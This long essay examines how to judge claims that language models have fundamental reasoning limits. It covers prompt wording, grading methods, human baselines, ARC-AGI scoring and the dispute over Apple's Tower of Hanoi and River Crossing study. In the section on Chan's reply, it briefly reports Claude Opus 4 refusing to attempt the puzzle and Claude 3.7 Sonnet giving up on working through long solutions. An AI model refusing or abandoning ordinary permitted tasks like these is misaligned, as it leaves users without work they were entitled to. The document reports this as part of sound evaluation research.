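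Andong Hua and colleagues challenged the usual interpretation of such results in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025). They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates and traced much of the variation in scores to the grading methods. Some methods required exact wording and rejected correct answers that were phrased differently. Others compared only the probabilities that the model gave to each option, without using a written answer. When another AI model graded the answers by their meaning, scores varied much less between prompts and the ranking of the models became more consistent.

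This doesn't show that wording has no effect on models' answers. Hua and colleagues tested newer models than Sclar and colleagues did, which may explain part of the difference, and an AI judge also makes mistakes. But evaluators should read some of the answers that the grader rejected before concluding that a model is sensitive to wording.

Apple's grading program accepted several ways of writing a list of moves and removed comments before checking it, so the prompt's wording is less likely to have affected the grading there. The paper describes only one standard prompt for each puzzle, so it is unknown whether the wording affected the models' reasoning.

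The number of worked examples in the prompt can also change which model scores higher. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, tested small open models with four wordings of the instructions and four orders of the answer options. They ran all 16 combinations both without examples and with two solved examples. On 2,365 questions from the ARC-Easy science test, Llama-3.2-3B beat Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 percentage points without examples but lost by 16.6 points with two.

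Averaging the two results would put Qwen2-1.5B ahead by 6.4 points and hide the reversal. Across four benchmarks, Li and Ni found 16 such reversals among 270 comparisons, and averaging would have produced a single winner in 15 of them. They recommend averaging over details left out of a reported result, such as the exact wording, and giving separate scores for conditions stated with it, such as the number of examples.

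Most of the reversals involved Llama-3.2-3B. On ARC-Easy, the drop in its score disappeared when Li and Ni presented the two examples as earlier turns in a conversation instead of placing them directly before the question. The lower score therefore reflects how this model handled one prompt layout and is not evidence that it knew less science than its rival.

Li and Ni also measured how well a single configuration identifies which questions are hard for a model. They define reliability as the share of the differences between questions that would reappear with another configuration. For K configurations, it is

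Kr / (1 + (K − 1)r)

where r is the reliability of one. The highest value they found for a single configuration was 0.65. Averaging over four would raise that to 0.88, and over 16 to 0.97. A list of "questions this model can't answer" based on one prompt is therefore likely to include some that it could answer with another.

### Solving a problem once and solving it every time

A claimed limit may mean that a model can't solve a problem at all, or that it can't solve it reliably. Vendrow and colleagues argue that benchmarks have mostly tracked what models can do and neglected their reliability.

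If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, it has a 1 − (1 − p)^k chance of solving it at least once in k attempts and a p^k chance of solving it every time. At a success rate of 18.2%, DeepSeek-R1 would have about an 87% chance of solving the eight-disk puzzle at least once in ten attempts and about a 0.1% chance of solving it four times in a row.

One success is strong evidence of ability on that puzzle, because guessing is very unlikely to produce 255 legal moves that reach the goal, but one correct answer to a yes-or-no question would be almost no evidence. Occasional success is useful only if someone can recognize the right answer. A simulator can pick out a valid list of moves, but many real tasks have no such check.

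Shojaee and colleagues also measured how often at least one of several responses was correct, giving reasoning models and ordinary models the same total number of tokens. On the MATH-500 benchmark, both kinds did about equally well, which suggests that the ordinary models could solve many of the problems but did so less reliably. On the largest puzzles, both kinds failed even with several attempts. Repeated failure is better evidence of a missing ability than a low average score, although a limited number of attempts can't rule out rare successes.

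*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures this kind of reliability on questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 questions in families of four. Each family consists of an original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

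Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five got between 96% and 98% of questions right on a single attempt, and every family had at least one success. But when they required consistent success across repeated attempts and variants, the average for these five fell to 85.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the best score, 92.4%.

Some drop is unavoidable under the stricter standard. A model with an independent 97% chance of answering each question correctly would get four in a row right only 89% of the time. The lower figure therefore shows how much occasional errors matter to someone who needs every answer to be right, and isn't evidence of a second weakness.

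The difference was much larger for weaker models. Kelly and colleagues highlight 12 models that each succeeded at least once on at least 98.5% of families. The least reliable of them succeeded consistently on only 18.6%. For most families, it would therefore be accurate to say that this model cannot do the task reliably, but not that it cannot do it at all.

The choice of questions makes the test good at finding weaknesses, but it also makes these scores overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general. When Kelly and colleagues wrote the original questions in May and June 2026, they kept only those that at least one of five models had answered incorrectly at least once in four attempts. They also chose questions on which a failure would look absurd.

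Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with those questions than with questions about text and symbols. A model that miscounts the mugs in an image may still reason correctly from the wrong count.

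## Testing people on the same items

Testing people on the same items can show whether most people also fail a question that a model fails every time. It can also show whether the questions are clear and have answers that an ordinary person can find.

A few people answering correctly is enough to check that a question is sound. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) kept a question about a picture only if three people, working independently, all answered it correctly. It also required clear wording, a single answer supported by the picture, and no way to guess that answer from the text alone. A question that meets these requirements is unlikely to be broken. But the filter guarantees a high human score on the finished test, so that score wouldn't show how well people do on this kind of question in general. To learn what ordinary failure looks like, researchers need a larger sample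 that includes the people who fail.

### A human baseline for Apple's puzzles

Apple's study had no human baseline, which is the score of people who take the same test under stated conditions. Collecting one would be hard work for the participants, who would each have to write out 255 moves without a mistake to solve Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. At five seconds per move, that takes about 21 minutes, and ten disks take about 85. To have an even chance of a perfect eight-disk list, a person would have to average no more than one slip in about 370 moves.

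Participants should have scrap paper, because the models could write tens of thousands of tokens of notes, but not real disks, which would show them the current position. A second group without paper would be roughly comparable to the ordinary models, which write no separate reasoning.

If careful people with paper also scored close to zero, a low score on this test would not be enough to show that a system can't reason. The position of the first error would be more informative than the score, because it would show whether people's error rate per move also rises between five and eight disks. If people's rate rose as steeply as the models' did, the collapse would not indicate a weakness specific to language models. A flat rate among people would make such a weakness more likely.

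River Crossing with three pairs would be a quicker test. It takes only 11 crossings, so boredom and writing mistakes would explain few failures. If most people solved it, nobody could excuse the models' early errors by saying that people fail the puzzle too.

### Nested sentences: practice for people, none for models

A dispute about grammar shows how much testing conditions matter. In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", one subject and verb ("man" and "holds") sit inside another pair ("keys" and "are"). Linguists call this nesting, and many consider the ability to handle it central to human language.

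*Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), by Yair Lakretz and colleagues, tested 61 Italian psychology students. Each student read 540 Italian sentences, one word every half second, and judged whether each was correct. They received instructions, 40 practice sentences at the start of each of two sessions, and feedback after every answer. On the inner verb of the long nested sentences, the students did only slightly better than chance (p = 0.028), and an older type of language model did worse than chance.

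In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (2021), Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues then tested four versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in English. They gave each model the start of a sentence and checked whether it assigned a higher probability to the right verb form, such as "holds", than to the wrong one. The models made almost no errors on short sentences such as "The keys that the man holds are red". With three more words between "man" and "holds", they scored below chance in one condition, where the inner subject was singular and the nouns on either side of it were plural. Guessing would have given about 50%, so a score below chance means that the other nouns were misleading the models.

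The models had received no instructions, examples or feedback. The cognitive scientist Andrew Lampinen therefore put a few example sentences in the prompt and tested two versions of the language model Chinchilla, with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. Lappin (2026) reports in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* that with two examples, the smaller model did at least as well as people, and the larger one beat them on almost all the nested structures. With eight examples, both improved further. Even the two-example prompt contained less information than people had received.

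Lampinen changed the model as well as the prompt, so the better results could have come from the model alone. But Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, notes that GPT-3, which is much larger than GPT-2, also failed to beat chance in the difficult condition, so size alone is an unlikely explanation. Lampinen also reanalyzed the human data and found that people seemed to perform near chance the first few times they encountered the hardest structures, even after their practice sentences.

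The original finding still holds for GPT-2 when it is given no examples, and it may matter for ordinary text, which doesn't come with practice examples. But the comparison with people doesn't support the idea of a fundamental limit in transformers, because only the people had practice, and the two groups also worked in different languages and on different tasks.

### Asking for a judgment or measuring a preference

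A second dispute, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, concerned how to ask models about grammar. In 2023, Vittoria Dentella, Fritz Günther and Evelina Leivada asked three language models whether each of 80 English sentences was grammatical. The models did better than chance but much worse than people. They answered "yes" too often, and their answers often changed when the question was repeated.

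Hu, Mahowald and colleagues objected in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (2024) that this also tests whether a model knows what "grammatically correct" means. They paired each sentence with one that differed only in the grammatical feature being tested, and compared the probabilities the models gave the two, as in Hu and Frank's grammar test. By this measure, the models made few or no errors on every construction except center embedding, the kind of nesting in "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died". People judging those sentences one at a time got only 47.1% right.

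People were also more likely to accept a sentence the higher the probability a model assigned it relative to its partner (the correlations with surprisal, which falls as probability rises, were −0.74 and −0.67 for two OpenAI models). People often disagreed with the answer key. For example, 43% accepted "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the original study had marked as ungrammatical.

In their reply, the first group argued that probabilities don't allow a fair comparison, because nobody can read equivalent numbers off a person. They also argued that grammaticality is absolute, since a sentence either breaks a rule or doesn't, and that it is therefore different from a preference for one sentence over another. Millière answered that such preferences still show whether a model is sensitive to a rule.

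Later work gives the first group some support. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) examined 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. Probability separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when they weren't in matched pairs, because it also depends on what a sentence means. So a model's probabilities can show which of two similar sentences it favors, but not whether it treats a single sentence as grammatical.

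The fairest comparison in the exchange drew less attention. Dentella and colleagues had let the models answer freely, while people pressed one of two keys. When Hu and colleagues gave four models the same question and two choices as people, the bias towards yes disappeared in all but one. The two older models still scored near chance, so the original finding about explicit judgments holds for them. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than people on the original answer key, but on sentences that native speakers disagree about, this only means that the models agreed with the linguists who wrote the key.

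### Human testing of the ARC-AGI puzzles

The ARC-AGI benchmarks, made by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, rely heavily on human testing. The foundation designs them to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". ARC-AGI-2 shows pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games with no instructions, so the player has to discover the goal as well as the rules. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, and the foundation's report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describe how they tested people:

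| | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 407 | 486 |
| Recorded attempts | 13,405 | 2,893 |
| Candidates tested | 1,848 test grids | 414 games |
| Rule for keeping an item | At least two people solved it | At least two of ten people completed every level on first sight |
| Session | 90 minutes | 90 minutes, at most 30 per game |
| Pay | $115–150, plus $5 per solved task | $115–140, plus $5 per solved game |

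This was a large improvement on the first ARC-AGI, whose organizers had tested the hidden puzzles on just two people, who scored 97% and 98%. But the fact that at least two people solved an item shows only that it is solvable, and is weak evidence of typical performance. A game that only one person in five could solve would still have a 62% chance of passing the two-out-of-ten rule. People solved every final ARC-AGI-2 task at least twice, yet they succeeded in only 66% of their attempts at individual test grids. *H-ARC* (2024), an independent study of the first benchmark, also separates solvability from typical performance. It found that 98.8% of the tasks were solved by at least one of about ten online participants, a figure that reflects the best of the ten people on each task.

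In May 2025, the best models scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2, far below the average person's score. The winning entry in that year's competition, a system built for the purpose, reached 24%. The ARC Prize Foundation reported scores of 0.50% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.40% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on ARC-AGI-3 when it released the benchmark in March 2026. Newer models have come out since then.

The foundation contrasts these scores of below 1% with people who "can solve 100% of the environments". The two percentages measure different things. The human figure means that at least two people completed each game, while a model's score depends on how many actions it needed:

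level score = min(1.15, h/a)²

Here a is the model's number of actions and h is the human baseline, roughly the median among people who completed the level. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth a fifteenth of the total, so a model that completes only the first level of every game, using between three and four times the human number of actions, could score just 0.5%. By the same formula, many of the people in the study would score well below 100%, because some failed to finish and half of those who finished needed more actions than the median.

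The foundation also stops a model after five times the human median number of actions, while people had only a time limit. It says this cap has a negligible effect on scores because completing a level in more actions than that would earn less than 4% for the level, but even a few percent is not negligible next to a score of 0.5%.

A bigger disagreement concerns harnesses, the software around a model that can store its history and give it tools. On one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On a second game, it scored 0.0% both ways. The foundation excludes harnesses from its official ranking because their designers may build in their own knowledge of the games, and because people solved the games without tools or advice. It concludes that the input format isn't what holds models back. This follows for the first game, but the second doesn't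 settle the question. The Duke harness also let the model search its past moves with code, so some of the gain may have come from better memory, which people taking the test already have.

Outside researchers can't easily settle this. *Schema* (2026) explains that they can test only the 25 public games, while the foundation keeps the other 110 for its own evaluations and competitions. The foundation doesn't accept scores on the public games as a measure of progress, since developers may have prepared for them.

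### Sorting visual failures by cause

A gap between people's and models' scores doesn't show which ability the models lack. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the missing ability by asking 522 questions about images and videos, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones or why somebody stopped running after a bus. Twenty people got 93.1% right, while the best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, got 53.6%.

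The researchers sorted 8,573 failed answers by cause. They attributed 53% to errors of perception, such as misjudging a size or mistaking who someone is. Another 41% were failures to infer something the picture doesn't show directly, such as a motive or an earlier event. Only 5% were errors of abstract reasoning, in which a model had the facts right and drew the wrong conclusion.

The 5% partly reflects the choice of questions. Guo and colleagues left out anything that required calculation or specialist knowledge, so there were few chances for a long argument to go wrong. Labeling the cause of a wrong answer is also weaker evidence than removing the suspected cause and testing again. Su and colleagues say that a model's failures on their own visual test don't establish what caused them.

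One of Guo and colleagues' experiments comes closer to such a control. They let four combinations of model and harness use tools to inspect the images for 388 of the questions. Total failures fell from 944 to 759, and the drop included many missed cues and misidentified objects. But mistakes about depth, in which a model took two things that overlap in the picture to be lined up in space, hardly changed (102 before, 101 after). Closer inspection evidently helps models notice cues and identify objects, but not judge depth. The harness also gave the models many more steps, so better vision may not explain the whole gain.

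The human score also needs careful interpretation. Reviewers kept only 15.1% of the original questions, and three in a row had to approve a question for it to stay, which favors questions that people find easy. The reported figures are also consistent with only one human answer per question. If so, they can't show how much people differ. Guo and colleagues warn that agreement within a narrow group of annotators doesn't prove that everyone would read a social scene the same way.

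### Conditions to match

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology, lists what developers should publish about a human baseline: the number of participants, their qualifications, how researchers recruited them, the testing conditions, and the resources they could use. Developers should also report every difference between the human test and the AI test. If there is no human baseline, they should explain why and offer another point of comparison, such as expert judgment. These recommendations apply equally well to puzzles.

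| Condition | A mismatch that distorts the comparison | A fairer arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | People read an explanation and the model sees only the item | Give both the same text |
| Practice | One side has worked examples or feedback | Give both the same examples, and also test both without any |
| Time | People stop after 30 minutes and models at a token or action limit | Report both limits and how many attempts reached them |
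| Aids | One side has notes, a calculator or code | Test both with and without aids |
| Incentives | Bored people give up or rush | Pay for correct answers and report who dropped out |
| Recruitment | The sample differs from the people the claim is about | Name the group and recruit from it |
| Scoring | The best of ten people against a model's average | Use the same statistic for both |

Some of these conditions can't match exactly. A model may have trained on thousands of similar puzzles before the test, while the puzzles were new to the people who took it. *ARC-AGI-3* mentions that Gemini 3 used the benchmark's number code for colors in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned the code or the benchmark.

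Incentives can also backfire. In the ARC-AGI-3 sessions, a few participants skipped difficult games to collect the $5 bonus on easier ones. The foundation excluded their sessions, along with any attempt of 30 actions or fewer. Both exclusions are reasonable, but leaving out people who give up can raise the human success rate, just as leaving out badly formatted answers can raise a model's.

"Human performance" may refer to very different groups. *VISTA* (2026) compares models with people on three benchmarks. One organizer recruited 486 members of the public, another 106 people through the online platform Prolific, and the third 16 adults with at least a bachelor's degree. A model could be above the human level on one of these tests and below it on another just because the organizers recruited different people.

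### What a human comparison cannot show

If people also fail to write 255 correct moves, that weakens the argument that the model lacks an ability people have. The model's list is still wrong, though, and will still cause problems for anyone who relies on it. Human error rates are a poor safety standard for work that people normally give to software or have a colleague check.

People and models can also fail the same item for different reasons. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) argues that people stumble over center-embedded sentences because they run out of time and working memory, and that nothing suggests more of either would change a language model's behavior. This argument applies better to models that answer directly than to reasoning models, which can use extra time by writing more. Researchers can test it by giving people more time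 and paper, giving models a higher output limit, and checking whether either group improves.

Two systems may also do equally well for different reasons. *Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models with Italian speakers who had judged the meanings of made-up words. When the task was to match a made-up word to one of two real words, GPT-4o agreed with individual people 59.7% of the time, about as often as fastText (58.1%), a much simpler program that compares words by their letter sequences. When the options were also made-up words, fastText's agreement rose to 66.3%, while GPT-4o's fell to 53.8%, which was not significantly better than chance. The cue that predicted when fastText would agree with people did not consistently predict when the language models would. The first result alone might have suggested that both programs judged the words in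 the same way.

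## Judging a rebuttal and the limit it may leave standing

A critic who finds a flaw in a study still has to show that the flaw caused the result. Five questions help to work out how much of the original result a rebuttal removes:

1. Does the flaw affect the puzzles on which the model first fails? If it only affects larger ones, the earlier failures remain unexplained.
2. Does the model succeed once somebody fixes the flaw? Until someone tries, the flaw is only a possible cause.
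3. Does the corrected test need the same ability? If not, the model may just have passed an easier test.
4. Is the evidence as strong as what the critic demands of the original study?
5. Did the critic predict the new result, or find an explanation for results that were already known? Many explanations can fit a known result.

"The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking" is a good test case for these questions because it points out a proven error in Apple's study but also includes several guesses and an argument that had to be withdrawn.

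### How the token argument changed

In the original version of their comment, Opus and Lawsen argued that the Tower of Hanoi tests "exceed" the models' output limits. In the revised version, they argued only that the tests "risk exceeding" those limits.

The original argument relied on an instruction in Apple's prompt to include the complete list of moves whenever exploring a solution. Opus and Lawsen took this to mean that a model had to write out its whole list again at every step. For a solution of M moves, the lists would contain one move, then two, and so on up to M, for a total of M(M + 1)/2 moves. At 10 tokens per move, six disks would need 20,160 tokens and seven would need 81,280. A budget of 64,000 tokens would run out at seven disks, about where Apple's researchers say the collapse begins.

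The match rested on a wrong assumption. Readers pointed out that on large puzzles, models go straight to the final list. Apple's results also contradict the assumption. If it were right, the eight-disk puzzle would have needed 326,400 tokens, about five times the budget, yet DeepSeek-R1 solved that puzzle in 18.2% of its responses.

A footnote in the revised version explains that Claude's draft had correctly assumed that the number of tokens grows in proportion to the number of moves, and that a person who reviewed the draft suggested the mistaken reading. Many readers had blamed the comment's mistakes on AI hallucinations.

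The corrected calculation puts the limit at 12 or 13 disks, and Opus and Lawsen admit that most models collapse "well before these theoretical limits". So the output budget can't explain where the collapse begins. They now suggest instead that models choose to stop early, and say that "the high-level conclusion remains unchanged".

A rebuttal's new explanation needs its own evidence. Here the rebuttal's evidence is one response, quoted by an X user, in which a model cut its list of moves short. The explanation also fits badly with a test by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had to give only a few moves at a time and still failed once there were about eight disks. Apple had not tested that model, so the result counts against the explanation without ruling it out for the models Apple did test.

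### The impossible puzzles and the program

The comment's best point, and the only proven one, is that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a three-seat boat. But it doesn't explain the failures at three pairs.

Opus and Lawsen also claim that models lost marks for correctly recognizing that these puzzles were impossible, but they provide no transcripts to support this. Even a transcript might not be enough, because OpenAI's o4-mini sometimes called solvable River Crossing puzzles impossible when Khan and colleagues tested it without tools. Calling a six-pair puzzle impossible shows that a model recognized the problem only if it doesn't also call the solvable five-pair puzzle impossible.

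The rebuttal's other main result, the short Lua program for 15 disks, doesn't show that models have the ability Apple tested, and it comes from an unreported number of attempts.

The rebuttal's two conclusions differ in strength. The weaker one is that Apple's results don't support claims about fundamental limits of reasoning. That is reasonable, since failures by a few models on four puzzles can't establish a fundamental limit. The stronger one is that the results "primarily reflect experimental design limitations". That doesn't follow, because the flaws don't explain the failures at eight disks and three pairs.

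The critics' practical advice is good. They recommend checking that puzzles have solutions before testing any model, separating reasoning from limits on output, and accepting answers in more than one form. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped the puzzle sizes that the critics had correctly objected to.

### A joke that readers took seriously

According to a note in the revised version, Lawsen had the idea, ran the experiments and spotted the River Crossing error, and Claude did most of the writing. Lawsen removed Claude's name because the preprint site doesn't allow AI systems as authors, but he still thinks Claude deserved to be first author.

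Lawsen later said he had meant the comment as "obvious satire". In a passage that Kellogg (2025) quotes, he recalls a researcher telling him that conference reviewers regularly have to read submissions of about this quality. That was when he realized he had "messed up". The Decoder reported that he found the attention "kind of scary".

Readers had some excuse for missing the joke, since the main text of the revised version doesn't mention it. Lawsen also corrected the calculations and defended the conclusion, as the author of a serious paper would.

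Within two weeks of the comment, "The Illusion of the Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking" appeared, and its abstract calls the comment "a compelling critique" (Economist Writing Every Day's *Illusions of Illusions of Reasoning* (2025) reprints the passage). That October, *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) cited the comment as a serious source and repeated its claim that every step requires the full list of moves, which the comment's revised version had dropped. The October paper did sensibly test only Tower of Hanoi with up to eight disks, so every puzzle had a solution that fitted into the budget.

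Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a longtime critic of language models, went to the other extreme in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. He dismissed the comment as an "error-ridden joke" and judged that Apple's paper still looked basically correct. But even if the comment was a joke, it correctly pointed out that six pairs can't cross the river in a boat with three seats.

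A few days earlier, when some critics dismissed Apple's study because its first author was an intern, Marcus himself replied that "what really matters is the quality of the work" (Marcus, *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, 2025). Lawsen's comment should be judged by the same standard.

### Khan and colleagues on limited resources

Khan and colleagues are best known for arguing that Apple should have allowed tools, but they also blame the output budget. They calculate that at about eight tokens per move, a model must run out of tokens at around 13 disks. The failures Apple reported begin at seven or eight disks, so Khan and colleagues are wrong to say that their calculation matches them. They even cite the revised version of Lawsen's comment, which says the collapse comes well before the limit.

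They add that reasoning takes up another 10,000 to 20,000 tokens, so the true limit must be below 13 disks. But by their own figures, a list for 12 disks takes about 33,000 tokens, which leaves room for 20,000 tokens of reasoning. The list for eight disks takes only about 2,000 tokens.

Their argument about accumulating errors has the same problem. A model that gets 99.99% of moves right would complete 13 disks only 44% of the time, so they suggest that the collapse may be what probability theory predicts. But the same model would complete eight disks 97% of the time, so that error rate doesn't explain why the models failed there.

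The rebuttal's argument about River Crossing is that the puzzle is PSPACE-complete, a class of problems whose large instances can be extremely hard. Even if this were true of Apple's version, it wouldn't explain a failure with three pairs, where a solver who doesn't track which individual is which has at most 32 positions to consider.

Khan and colleagues are right to criticize Apple for reporting average scores without confidence intervals, particularly for the medium-sized puzzles, where the reasoning models seemed to have an advantage. But their own comparison of models with and without tools is based on three shared ChatGPT conversations. They call the difference between two of them a "powerful, direct validation" of their thesis, although repeating the conversations might have given a different result.

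One of their results even supports Apple. Without tools, o4-mini, which Apple had not tested, failed River Crossing with five pairs and three seats. That puzzle can be solved in 11 crossings, so neither impossibility nor length explains the failure.

### Chan on reading the responses

Lawrence Chan's reply is more careful because he reran part of the experiment and read what the models wrote. In *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (2025), he reports that with nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task needed too many tokens to do by hand, gave the correct algorithm, and then listed the wrong moves without reasoning about them.

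In one of Apple's best replies to its critics, Shojaee and colleagues argue that the output limit can't have caused the failures because the first error usually comes long before the end of the list. That rules out truncation, but it doesn't rule out Chan's explanation, because a model that stopped working through the problem and produced a hasty list would also make early errors.

However, Chan saw this behavior from nine disks up, and accuracy had already collapsed at eight. He also doesn't say how many responses he read. He mentions that Claude Opus 4 regularly refused to try the puzzle in the chatbot app, but that model is newer than the ones Apple tested, and an app may give a model extra instructions that change its behavior.

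He goes too far about the puzzles he didn't check. He found ordinary explanations for Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing, and writes that he would be surprised if similar problems didn't affect the other two. But Checker Jumping with four checkers of each color can be solved in only 24 moves, so it is neither impossible nor too long to write out. That test could have some other flaw, but someone would need to show what it is.

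Chan argues more broadly that reasoning isn't something a system either has or lacks. People catch a ball without solving equations, and mathematicians rely heavily on intuition. He doubts he could write out 1,023 disk moves without a mistake and would write a program instead, which he says would mean, by Apple's logic, that he lacks generalizable reasoning.

This is a good objection to the claim about reasoning in general, but it doesn't affect the narrower claim that the models can't carry out long procedures reliably. Chan accepts that Apple's results may show a real limit of that kind, and calls the narrower claim "a very different claim".

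He would want three things from anyone who claims a fundamental limit:

- The evidence should be a strong trend across many tasks or a theorem that applies to real models, since results from a few toy problems have often failed to generalize.
- The argument should deal with what models already do well, such as writing code, and explain why the limit matters anyway.
- There should be a reason to expect the limit to survive further research.

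He thinks there are better candidates than Tower of Hanoi, including worse performance on very long texts, sensitivity to the wording of a prompt, and false statements about sources. He doesn't claim that any of these is permanent.

### What a change of names did to River Crossing

The most useful observation in Chan's post is in a footnote. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that models fail River Crossing because larger versions are rare on the web. Chan easily found solutions for three pairs and a two-seat boat, including on Wikipedia, but they were listed under the puzzle's older names, "jealous husbands" and "missionaries and cannibals." The models seemed to do much better when he used either of those names instead of actors and agents.

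Familiar names might make the rules easier to understand. But Chan also noticed that the models sometimes gave the correct answer even though their written reasoning had never reached it. He suspects the models had memorized the solution.

If he is right, the better scores don't show that the models could solve the puzzle. Apple's unfamiliar names would have made the test fairer by preventing the models from recalling the answer, and the models failed that test. Chan calls this the best case he can make for Apple's paper.

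He gives no success rates, so his observation still needs testing. Researchers could run the three-pair puzzle many times with actors, husbands and several invented pairs of roles. They could also keep the familiar names but change the puzzle slightly, for example by starting with some people already across. A model that had only memorized the standard solution should do badly on the altered version, but one that interpreted the rules more accurately should still do well.

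### Marcus's counter-replies

Marcus's "Seven replies" accepts that the longest Tower of Hanoi answers wouldn't fit into some models' output. Its strongest argument is that the models already failed with eight disks, which take only 255 moves. This was a good answer to the original version of Lawsen's comment, and it is an equally good answer to Khan and colleagues.

He also points out that a larger model may well do better, but nobody knows in advance which size of puzzle it can handle. A user who sees it succeed with six disks may wrongly trust it with eight. This remains a problem even if every new model can handle a few more disks than the last.

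Some of his other replies change the question. When critics say that people would also make mistakes, he answers that we build machines to avoid human mistakes. That explains why the failure matters, but not what caused it. When critics say that models can solve the puzzles by writing code, he counts this as a win for combining neural networks with symbolic methods, which he has long advocated. He may be right, but a language model wrote the code, so the result is also evidence of what the model can do.

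Marcus concludes that none of the objections are compelling, but his essay doesn't mention the objection about the impossible River Crossing puzzles, which is the only one with a mathematical proof.

He cites a study from the software company Salesforce to show that Apple's findings are part of a pattern. Models in that study succeeded only 35% of the time on tasks that took several turns of conversation, which he says would "presumably" require reasoning and algorithmic precision. Low scores on different tests support each other only if each test has been checked for flaws and passed. Otherwise, the low scores may have unrelated causes.

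Marcus concludes that "scaling is not the answer", meaning that making models bigger won't lead to human-level AI. Apple's study wasn't designed to test that, since it compared models with and without written reasoning and didn't systematically vary their size. In "Five quick updates", Marcus also quotes with approval an engineer who called language models decent solvers of problems that are already solved. That doesn't fit Apple's results, since the models failed Tower of Hanoi, a long-solved problem, with eight disks.

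The programmer Simon Willison objected to Marcus on different grounds. Willison doesn't care whether language models will lead to human-level AI, only whether they are useful now, and he finds them more interesting when they can use tools. Marcus answered that a technology can be useful even when its promoters' claims are wrong. Both can be right, but neither point helps explain why the models failed with eight disks.

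### Where Apple's own reply goes too far

The appendix to Apple's revised paper deals well with where the failures begin, but it overstates the case against letting models use tools. Shojaee and colleagues write that allowing tools "would tell us nothing" about how well models understand a problem or carry out its steps, but such tests helped show that models knew the method for Tower of Hanoi and had trouble carrying it out.

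The researchers also make claims about training data that are hard to reconcile. They chose puzzles partly to avoid answers that models had seen in training. In the appendix, they object to tool use because standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data. They attribute the early failure on River Crossing to models having seen too few examples of it. Each claim could be true of a different puzzle or form of answer, but together they mean that familiarity, which the study didn't measure, may have affected the results.

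### Mistakes that both sides make

Several mistakes come up repeatedly in these replies, and people who claim limits make matching ones.

Critics sometimes dismiss all of a paper's results because of one flaw. Opus and Lawsen blame Apple's findings as a whole mainly on the design of the experiment, but their comment never mentions the Checker Jumping puzzle. It is also a mistake to dismiss all of a model's abilities because of one failure. Marcus, in *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, writes that we are not going to "solve physics" with systems that can't manage eight disks. But that task takes 255 moves, and a physicist might also make a mistake writing them all out.

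A rebuttal can also easily replace a hard task with an easier one. Khan and colleagues say that a model with tools mastered puzzles far more complex than those it had failed. Their main example, with 20 pairs and a four-seat boat, has a longer solution but follows a simple repeating pattern. People who claim limits may do the reverse and describe a hard task as an easy one. The Guardian's headline for a version of Marcus's first essay on the subject referred to "puzzles a child can do". A child may well be able to solve Tower of Hanoi with three disks, which takes seven moves, but the models could solve that too.

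A newer model's success doesn't show that an older one never failed. Three of the four models in Opus and Lawsen's Lua test were not in Apple's study, so their results can't explain what went wrong for the models that were. A failure may also disappear in later models. Chan recalls that in 2020 GPT-3 could barely do two-digit arithmetic. That soon turned out not to be a fundamental limit of language models.

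Finally, both sides present possible explanations as established ones. Opus and Lawsen say that the single response they quote "demonstrates" that models understand the pattern and choose to stop. Marcus argues that people fail such puzzles because they run out of memory, and that this can't explain the failures of language models, which have gigabytes of it. But we can't infer from a computer's storage capacity how well a model keeps track of disks over hundreds of moves. In the running-sum experiments by Sinha and colleagues, models lost track of a single number within a few turns, although every earlier total was still in the text.
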